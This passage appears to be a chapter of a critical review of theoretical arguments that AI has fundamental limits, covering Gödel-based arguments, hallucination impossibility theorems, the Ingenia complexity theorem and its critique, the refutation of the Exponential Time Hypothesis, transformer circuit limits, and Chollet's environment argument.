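The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He was more careful than Lucas about what people can know. A method of proof is sound if everything it proves is true, and his basic argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians find truths by following some algorithm $F$.
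2. They know that their methods are sound.
3. They could recognise $F$ as the algorithm they follow.
4. They would then know that $F$ is sound, and so that its Gödel sentence is true.
5. $F$ can't prove that sentence, so they aren't merely following $F$.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, attacked the third step by arguing that people can't tell by introspection which algorithm they follow. They might find out by studying brains, but then they would be using information from outside $F$, and no contradiction would follow. Penrose had argued that mathematicians could check $F$ directly, axiom by axiom and rule by rule. Chalmers replied that $F$ might be a simulation of a whole brain or a neural network, with no short list of axioms to check. Developers of today's language models likewise have a complete record of the connection strengths but can't read a set of axioms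 from it.

In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but thought it far-fetched, because it would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which had no bearing on our ancestors' survival. He found it more plausible that natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But a general capacity to learn would have been just as useful to our ancestors if it was computational, so its usefulness is no evidence of whether it is.

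Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what human understanding can perceive in principle. This makes the premise about soundness a claim about an ideal mathematician. If we may ignore the errors people would eventually correct, we may do the same for machines, and by that standard the machine that revises its answers gets every halting question right.

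His second argument, from 1994, doesn't require knowing which algorithm people follow. Suppose a mathematician, Maria, assumes for the sake of argument that she is $F$. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that $F$ is sound, and that so is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption "Maria is $F$". The Gödel sentence of $F'$ is therefore true, and $F'$ can't prove it. But Maria has just derived that sentence using only what $F'$ contains, so she can't be $F$.

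Chalmers thought this argument much stronger, and he found the fault in Maria's certainty that she is sound. Adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that such certainty produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a computer:

1. Let $G$ be the sentence "Maria does not believe $G$".
2. If Maria believed $G$, she would also believe that she believed it, so her beliefs would contradict each other.
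3. Maria is certain that her beliefs are consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe $G$.
4. That conclusion is $G$ itself. Maria now believes $G$, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if we consider only Maria's assertions that particular programs never stop, because $G$ isn't one of those. He described a believer that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones, and that can trust itself without contradiction. This shows that self-trust isn't always inconsistent. But his believer relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies answers no program could compute, so the example doesn't show that human mathematicians know they are sound, which the argument requires.

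Lucas and Penrose's argument counts as refuted because its conclusion depends on premises they couldn't support. Human thought may still turn out to be non-computational for some other reason.

### The halting problem in recent arguments

Recent writers have applied the same theorems to language models and agents. For example, heise online's *How Gödel and Turing outlined the limits of AI* connects them with chatbots inventing book titles. But the theorems can't explain this error, because whether a book exists is a decidable question that a librarian or a short program can answer by checking a catalogue.

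*Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) uses the halting problem to ask whether AI coding agents could automate programming completely. Turing's theorem rules out a tool that correctly predicts, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Human programmers manage without one. If they can't tell whether a loop will end, they can limit it to a million rounds, and so can an agent.

*The Infinite Choice Barrier* concludes that algorithmic general intelligence is uncomputable. It argues that algorithms can compute only decidable problems, while humans can also decide undecidable ones, though they "may still be wrong". This comparison requires algorithms to be correct but allows humans to make mistakes. If programs were allowed mistakes too, one that always answers "yes" would count as deciding every halting question.

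Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with the difficulty of forecasting chaotic systems. He argues that no consistent reasoner following computable rules can work out, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate. He sketches a proof and concludes that these limits persist regardless of scale.

Even if the sketch is right, it shows only that no single method works for every environment. For one environment in which errors grow at a known rate, Ganguly's formula gives a time by which a forecast must have failed. Weather forecasters learn how far ahead to trust their forecasts by comparing old ones with what happened, without a proof that covers all possible weather. Ganguly also suggests that errors build up in long chains of reasoning for this reason, but he calls this illustrative rather than empirical. The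 verdict on his limit is "true but too weak to matter", and he gives no reason to think that people escape it.

### Must a language model state falsehoods?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its information. Several theorems seem to make this unavoidable. Karpowicz (2025) summarises several of them in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* and adds his own. For one of these theorems, Xu and colleagues (2024) define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and a computable function representing the truth. No model can learn every computable function, so every model must hallucinate for some of them.

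A diagonal argument pairs each model $n$ with question $n$ from an infinite list and defines the right answer as something other than what the model answers, so every model gets at least one question wrong. This requires infinitely many questions and right answers chosen so that each model fails, but a lookup table can correctly answer any finite set of questions with settled answers. The argument also doesn't show how often errors occur. Karpowicz cites a result by Suzuki and colleagues (2025) that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

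Whether hallucination is unavoidable depends partly on whether the model may decline to answer. Taken literally, a definition that counts every mismatch with the correct answer also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination. If we count only false statements, a model that always declines never hallucinates, and a useful model can decline more selectively. For example, a machine asked whether a program halts could run it for a million steps, then answer "stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, and it would never be wrong. Turing's theorem implies that a reliable machine will leave some of these questions unanswered, but not that it will make false statements.

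Karpowicz reports a statistical theorem, proved by Kalai and Vempala (2024), that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 70 per cent of the statements it gives a 70 per cent probability are true. The theorem is most relevant to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. It applies to a model that keeps generating statements in line with its probabilities. A developer can instead train the model to decline to answer when its probability of being right is low.

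Scoring rules affect whether a model guesses or leaves an answer blank. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well will guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent.

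Karpowicz's own theorem treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. When they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no unjustified confidence, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer the knowledge allows. He illustrates the trade-offs with a question about trade talks whose outcome the model doesn't know. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent, or report that the talks took place and that it doesn't know how they ended. The second answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and its drawback, according to Karpowicz, is that users may find it unsatisfying. He also states that his theorem establishes excess confidence, under certain ways of measuring it, but doesn't prove that any answer must be false, since a correct answer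 can also be given with excess confidence.

The claim that language models must state falsehoods is therefore true only of a narrower class of machines, mainly those that have to answer every question, and a person who had to do the same would state falsehoods too.

### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use the theorems more cautiously. They don't claim that people can do something machines can't. They argue that settling open questions in mathematics will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. Their argument has three main premises:

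- P1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the general problem of deciding which statements have proofs accurately measures how difficult this is.
- P2. That general problem is extremely hard. For the usual axioms of mathematics, no algorithm solves it.
- P3. Computers that people can build and use can't manage arbitrary cases of such a hard problem.

They conclude that AI will not make finding proofs substantially easier. Restricting the subject doesn't necessarily help. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is true. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the number of steps it needs can grow as fast as $2^{2^{cn}}$, where $n$ is the length of the statement and $c$ is a positive constant.

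Dean and Naibo knew that computers had already settled some open questions, and they examined three cases. William McCune's program solved the Robbins problem in algebra, and the successful run took eight days. Marijn Heule and colleagues used a program to show that anyone who colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 using two colours must give the same colour to three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, but can avoid this if the numbers stop at 7,824. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes. FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote short programs, found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

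According to Dean and Naibo, all three successes came from brute-force search (generating candidates and testing them) and concerned statements of low logical complexity. Logical complexity measures how a statement uses "there is" and "for every" over infinitely many numbers. In the table, the dots stand for a condition that a computer can check for any given numbers.

| Form | Name | Example | What testing numbers can do |
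|---|---|---|---|
| There is an $x$ such that … | $\Sigma_1$ | Some $n$ makes a one-coloured triple unavoidable | Prove it, by finding $x$ |
| For every $x$, … | $\Pi_1$ | The Riemann hypothesis, suitably restated | Refute it, by finding a counterexample |
| For every $x$ there is a $y$ such that … | $\Pi_2$ | However far one counts, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two | Neither, in general |

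Most famous open questions about numbers are at least $\Pi_1$. Dean and Naibo expected machine successes to remain brute-force solutions of $\Sigma_1$ statements. They thought an automated solution of a high-profile problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem, might be a long way off.

Within two years, AI systems had solved or helped to solve both. The Riemann hypothesis is $\Pi_1$, so nobody could have proved it by testing numbers. The weaker version that OpenAI's model proved in October has, on its face, a more complex logical form: there is a distance such that every nontrivial zero stays at least that far from the edge of the critical strip. These results count against the claim that machines succeed only with $\Sigma_1$ statements.

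Dean and Naibo considered a defender's reply that "this statement has a proof" is always $\Sigma_1$, because a computer can search through all possible proofs. But the same is true of every theorem that people have proved, so on this reading logical complexity no longer distinguishes the problems machines can solve from the rest.

Blind search through proofs soon becomes hopeless, which weakens the defender's remaining reply that the machines used brute force. If each step offers ten choices, there are $10^{100}$ possible proofs of a hundred steps. FunSearch needed about 2.5 million rounds, although the grid has more than $10^{1975}$ sets of points. Dean and Naibo admitted they couldn't fully explain why so few rounds were enough. They contrasted brute force with reasoning by analogy and borrowing methods from apparently unrelated areas. Claude's suggestion for imitating Stepanov's repeated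 zeros was an analogy of this kind.

The proofs of 2026 are consistent with the theorems. There is still no algorithm that decides every mathematical statement, and OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the problems it received in October, so finding proofs is still hard. We also can't tell from the Riemann proof how far a machine would have got without an expert. But the record does undermine the first premise. Dean and Naibo had acknowledged that the questions mathematicians choose to study might be easier than arbitrary ones, and the difficulty of the general problem turned out to be a poor guide to how machines would do on the questions mathematicians choose. The verdict on their practical conclusion is "refuted".

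Logical complexity might still track how hard proofs are to find. If so, machines should do worse on $\Pi_2$ problems than on $\Pi_1$ problems that mathematicians had rated equally difficult. Someone could test this by classifying the problems OpenAI gave its model, including those on which it made no progress, and comparing success rates.

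## Proofs that human-level AI would cost too much computation

No algorithm solves the halting problem, however long it runs. Many other problems have known algorithms that are too slow to use on large cases. Newman's program for analysing every possible game of chess is an example. If building a human-level AI were a problem of this kind, such a machine could exist in principle, but we might never be able to build it. In 2024 six researchers from cognitive science, computer science and philosophy announced a proof that building one by training it on human behaviour is a problem of this kind.

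### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size $n$ of its input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. It is exponential if each extra unit of input multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as in $2^n$. The table gives running times for a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

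| $n$ | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | more than $10^{284}$ years |

If an algorithm takes $n^3$ steps on an input of size $n$, a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but if it takes $2^n$ steps, the inputs could be only about ten units larger. Researchers therefore call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. These labels are only a rough guide to how long algorithms take in practice. For $n=1{,}000$, a polynomial algorithm that takes $n^{10}$ steps needs $10^{30}$ steps, whereas an exponential algorithm that takes $1.01^n$ steps needs about 21,000.

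The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of the $n$ variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In a version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and every clause has to be true. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a faster method for 3-SAT that takes about $1.618^n$ steps multiplied by the length of the formula. Ignoring the formula's length, this cuts the time for 100 variables from 40 trillion years to about 25,000 years. If no clause has more than two variables, a polynomial-time method exists.

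Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, we can reduce the problem of colouring a map with three colours to 3-SAT. Each region gets three variables, one for each colour, and a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each border, three more clauses prevent the two neighbours from being both red, both green or both blue. A map with 20 regions and 45 borders becomes a formula with 60 variables and 155 clauses, so a fast method for 3-SAT would also let us decide quickly whether the map can be coloured this way.

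A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, and most experts think none does. To prove that a new problem is hard, researchers reduce a known hard problem to it.

NP-hardness is about the worst case, meaning a problem's hardest instances, and other instances can be much easier. For example, Heule's problem of colouring the whole numbers up to 7,825 was a satisfiability problem with more than $10^{2355}$ possible colourings, and his program settled it.

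### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagined an engineer called Dr Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. They assumed for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with what people do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

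They called Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Given a number $K$ and a way of drawing examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, Ingenia has to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, this program has to do slightly better than random behaviour would:

$$P\big(A(s)\in B_s\big)\ \ge\ q+\epsilon(n),\qquad q=\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}.$$

In this formula, $s$ is a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and written as $n$ binary digits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in $s$. The chance that a behaviour picked at random would look human is $q$. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be very small, provided they shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose a person might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000 possible ones. Random choices then look human 1 per cent of the time,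 and with $n=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon(n)=1/n$, a program that looked human 1.1 per cent of the time would pass.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its examples are pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ has $n$ binary digits and $y$ is 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some fast program of length at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program of that length is right with probability above $\tfrac12+2^{-n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=0.5$, that bound is less than one billionth above the $\tfrac12$ achieved by tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. Hirahara (2022) had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this task is NP-hard.

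The reduction has five steps:

1. Suppose that some learning method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to $M$, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, with $K=k$.
3. Test the program that $M$ produces on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

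This procedure runs in polynomial time and is very likely to give the right answer. A method like $M$ would therefore give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm, which hardly any expert believes is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues named the result the Ingenia theorem.

They concluded from it that any system a company can build in a realistic time will "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately". They called such systems "decoys" at best, and said that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They applied the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also ruled out building a mind piece by piece, because quickly making and assembling the pieces would be a fast solution to the whole problem.

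Two of them, Van Rooij and Guest, repeated the claim in June 2026. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. In a footnote, they allowed that AI systems may match people on narrowly defined tasks and denied only that the systems can do so across all domains. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Van Rooij said that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

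### Two meanings of one symbol

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof, which he describes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The description of Ingenia's task defines $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time. The second step of the reduction gives $M$ examples that have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on those examples. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

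The proof does work if $\mathcal{D}$ can be any such distribution throughout, and an appendix to the 2024 paper requires $M$ to learn no matter what the distribution is. But then AI-by-Learning is the task of learning any pattern that a small, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do this if secure ciphers exist.

The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but the conclusion requires every fast method to fail on the distribution of human behaviour. An NP-hard problem has infinitely many instances, and human behaviour would be only one of them. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-hard, when that formula might have only two variables in each clause and so be easy to solve.

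He also shows that the same argument would make learnable tasks intractable. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace people's behaviour with ImageNet's labels, every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to label the photographs ought to be intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it well in 2012. Guerzhoy's other example is learning to separate pictures whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from the rest. This task is trivial, so a defender of the proof can't say that it is intractable and that any success is a fluke, as they might about ImageNet.

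We can also put a child in Ingenia's place. A child learns the local language from examples of how people talk, and if cognition is computation, the child's brain is a learning method with modest resources. The theorem is supposed to apply to every method, so the child should fail too. A defender can answer that children are born with a bias towards the kinds of language that people speak. That is plausible, but it means that the data people produce can suit a learner, and the proof doesn't show that such data can't suit a machine.

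### What the hard cases look like

The hard cases in Hirahara's proof do not resemble human behaviour. Where a perfect program exists, it picks out certain digits of $x$ and outputs whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Finding such a rule is easy because each example gives one equation, and the school method of eliminating unknowns one at a time solves $n$ equations in about $n^3$ steps. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job.

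Writing out the rule takes about $n$ digits, one for each digit of $x$ to mark whether it counts. These cases therefore become easy if Ingenia may use a program slightly longer than $x$, the description of a single situation. Language models are far longer than their inputs. A model with 100 billion connection strengths, stored with 16 binary digits each, takes up 1.6 trillion digits, while an input of a million tokens takes up about 17 million digits.

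A defender can get a stronger theorem by dropping the length limit and relying on cryptography. Hirahara notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning is provably hard even when the learner's program may take any form that runs fast. If a cipher is secure, no fast method can learn to predict its output from examples. But people can't predict that output either, so a machine doesn't need this ability to behave like a person.

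### Can anyone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour. It isn't enough to require that a computer can sample the distribution of behaviour quickly, because that allows text no person would ever write. Human behaviour is highly structured; for example, people's chess moves follow the rules. Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others, because a learner that fails on arbitrary data may have the right biases for learning human behaviour.

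Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is as hard as any computation. People with pen and paper seem able to carry out any algorithm, so records of their answers might include cases that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy objects that learning becomes easier if the records include the written working. If they leave it out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, for example because someone enciphered a message with a secret random key as long as the message. Guerzhoy adds that people may carry out only algorithms that are already known, or similar ones, and the training data could contain programs for those.

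Guerzhoy doesn't claim that machine learning will produce human-level AI, and he agrees with the authors that nobody has proved it inevitable. He rejects van Rooij's suggestion on social media that the restriction to distributions a computer can sample quickly was significant. The authors don't seem to have published a reply to his paper. Van Rooij and Guest present the theorem as established and don't cite him.

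The claim about existing systems also fits the evidence badly. Van Rooij and colleagues write that these systems miss even the theorem's low standard, which is to look human slightly more often than random behaviour does. A random string of letters is almost never something a person would write, whereas language models constantly produce sentences a person might have written. They cite studies in which careful testing exposed errors unlike those people make, but these studies are evidence that models differ from people, not that models do no better than chance. A defender could say that the standard applies only as $n$ grows without limit, but then nothing follows from the theorem about any existing system.

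Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. A calculator multiplies unlike a person because it doesn't make the mistakes people do. Even a correct proof that machines can't imitate people would leave open how good they could become at mathematics or medicine.

The verdict on the argument from the Ingenia theorem is "refuted", because its conclusion about human-level AI doesn't follow from a theorem about learning in the worst case. Someone may still find another reason to think training can't produce human-level AI.

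### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments about computational cost often assume something stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that as the permitted clause length grows, the worst-case running time of the best possible algorithm approaches that of trying every assignment.

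Both hypotheses turned out to be false in October 2026. OpenAI announced on the 26th that its model had found a method that beats exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, the number of variables, as in $2^{\sqrt n}$. For 10,000 variables, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is $2^{100}$, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$ for trying every choice.

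Many proofs that other problems are hard assume one of these hypotheses. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk considered the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other. Standard methods take about $n^2$ steps for texts of length $n$, and they proved that no method can do substantially better unless SETH is false. Since SETH is false, their theorem no longer rules out a faster method, but it doesn't provide one.

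P versus NP is still open. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, P and NP differ, but they could still differ if it is false. As Cook explains, 3-SAT doesn't take exponential time, but as far as anyone knows it still takes more than polynomial time.

The Ingenia theorem also still holds, because Hirahara's proof doesn't assume ETH. But it doesn't establish van Rooij and colleagues' claim that anyone who tries to scale up to situations of human complexity will need an astronomical amount of time and data. Even if no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, that implies only that the running time eventually outgrows every polynomial. The function $n^{\log_2\log_2 n}$ does too, yet at $n=1{,}000$ it comes to about 9 billion steps, or nine seconds on the computer in the table. A defender needs a further assumption to get from "more than polynomial" to "exponential", and the best-known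 one has just turned out to be false.

### Limits that begin beyond any real size

The new algorithms, at least as OpenAI published them, have no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every choice. The main version needs at least $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A better version in an appendix still tries every choice if the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Neither version therefore saves time on any formula that a computer could store. Later algorithms may start to help at smaller sizes.

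Discouraging theorems can be just as remote from practice. Suppose that learning to behave like a person took

$$n^2+2^{\,n-1{,}000{,}000}$$

steps. This growth is exponential, so the problem would count as intractable. But for situations described in up to a million digits, the second term is never more than 1, and the cost is practically $n^2$. Both this formula and plain $2^n$ are consistent with a proof of NP-hardness, which doesn't reveal the size at which the trouble begins.

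Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a reliable lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI in the real world, but they don't say how large situations must be before the bound applies. They argue that human capacities can in principle handle an unlimited range of situations, but a person lives for a limited time and meets situations of limited complexity. Guerzhoy rejects the bound for another reason, that arbitrary data may be much harder to learn from than human data. Ingenia has some advantages, such as error-free examples, but having to learn from arbitrary data could make the task far harder.

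A defender can fairly reply that NP-hard problems often become difficult at sizes that people care about. Companies that schedule aircraft or plan delivery routes know this from experience with those particular problems. To show the same for learning human behaviour, someone would have to measure how the required computation grows as situations get more complicated, and the argument would then rest on observation and no longer be a priori.

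### What a transformer can compute in one pass

One theorem about computational limits does apply to the networks behind today's language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process every token of the input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each pass through the layers produces one new token. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can compute only what can be computed by a fixed-depth circuit whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. Their proof assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input's length, and that the numbers inside the network have few digits (at most proportional to the logarithm of that length).

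Most experts believe that such circuits can't solve certain step-by-step problems. One such problem is to give the final order of five different cups in a row after a list of swaps, such as "first and third" and then "second and fifth". If the experts are right, any given transformer that has to answer in a single pass will fail once the list is long enough.

Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit. The model can write out the order of the cups after the first swap, and that text becomes part of the input to the next pass. Each stage then involves only one swap, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a later paper that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

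The single-pass theorem doesn't establish how long the list must be before a transformer fails, and it could be very long. A network can first combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for about a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. So a model with many layers could in principle handle long lists in one pass, although nothing guarantees that it would learn this method in training.

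People face a similar restriction. Someone who glances at a list of fifty swaps and has to name the final order at once will probably get it wrong, but could easily work it out with a pencil. A ceiling argument from this theorem is "true only of a narrower class of machines", namely transformers that have to answer without any working. Developers now routinely let language models write thousands of tokens of working before answering.

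## Intelligence limited by its environment

Someone who would lose track of fifty swaps in their head can follow them easily on paper, so part of the ability comes from having pencil and paper. François Chollet made a similar point about human intelligence as a whole in his 2017 essay that cited the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, so a better brain on its own wouldn't achieve much. Other writers argue that people already perform close to the best possible level at some important tasks, or that slow experiments and institutions will hold machines back however intelligent they become. These claims need separate tests, because a machine can be very intelligent and still have to wait for a laboratory result.

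### Culture and tools

Yudkowsky quotes most of Chollet's examples in MIRI's reply. Children who grow up in the wild, Chollet wrote, can't acquire human language when they return to civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and probably knew a single language of fewer than 5,000 words. If the brain were what mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that defeat everyone else and take over the world, which they don't. (He also imagined a human brain in an octopus's body, which raises the separate question of whether intelligence needs a suitable body.)

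Chollet concluded that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He accepted that civilisation might one day build artificial brains more intelligent than a single person. But he thought that such a brain, like a single person, could not design its own successor, because that takes a whole civilisation.

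Written out, the argument has two stated premises and two hidden ones:

- P1. What a mind can do depends on its body, culture and tools as well as on its brain.
- P2. At present people's surroundings hold them back, and their brains don't.
- P3 (hidden). Machines will face the same bottleneck as people.
- P4 (hidden). A machine's environment stays fixed, or changes only as fast as human civilisation changes it.

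Nobody in the debate seems to reject P1. Yudkowsky's main reply is that P1 also holds for chimpanzees, whose brains are each one part of a larger system, and that this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. Our ancestors started out in much the same surroundings as other apes, without any books, and they could not have written the first one if those surroundings had capped intelligence.

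Chollet could answer that culture accumulated over thousands of generations and that no single clever ape produced it. That is true, but it concerns how long the process took with human brains, which have to relearn everything each generation, whereas programs can copy what they have learned.

The examples are also weaker than they look. Yudkowsky compares the feral children to the visual cortex, which doesn't develop properly without light in childhood. Children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. The feral children therefore show that a human brain needs company to develop, but not how much of the resulting intelligence comes from that company.

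As for people with very high IQs, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied only by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky adds an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour those genes. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and geniuses have much the same machinery as everyone else. So we can infer little about a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster from the gap between Einstein and an average person.

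P2 is also implausible. Yudkowsky imagines simulated AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster instead of 1,000. His figure may be wrong, but if brains were no bottleneck at all, the speed-up would have no effect, which is hard to believe.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with more of the essay than Yudkowsky did. He accepted that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone great influence, and mentioned the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that simulating many average people at high speed would accelerate discovery. He also disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. He thought it had been speeding up because scientists use their results to build better tools, as when quantum physics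 helped to produce new computers, which then helped physicists.

The record contradicts P4 more clearly than any other premise. Developers change a machine's surroundings all the time, by giving it a search engine, a proof checker or a place to keep notes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on Chollet's puzzle games once its software let it keep its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's agents failed to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem until they had a platform for dividing up the work. Both cases support Chollet's view that surroundings matter a great deal, but they count against his conclusion, because a change of software removed the obstacle without the need for a new civilisation.

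A machine may still need experience before it can use new surroundings well. Yudkowsky grants this but objects to the step from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that progress will be slow". Learning to control an unfamiliar body might take three decades or three days, and P1 is consistent with either.

We rate Chollet's argument "refuted" because its conclusion requires the environment to stay fixed. The argument still supports a limit on the effects of intelligence, since what a mind can accomplish at any given moment depends on the tools within its reach.

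### What Chollet holds now

Chollet has since changed his emphasis. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that efficiency has a maximum. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing makes little difference.

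He conceded that individual people haven't reached the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thought people could mostly get these from external tools. He no longer seems to expect slow progress. His company aims at "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime", according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*, and Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview, reports that he expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030. So his present argument is about headroom, the room left above the best human performance, and has little to do with a fixed environment.

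Even if the bound exists, the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close existing intelligence is to that bound. To find that out, we have to look at particular tasks.

### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two such tasks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that both tasks have a high irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, mostly ones like chess where speed matters.

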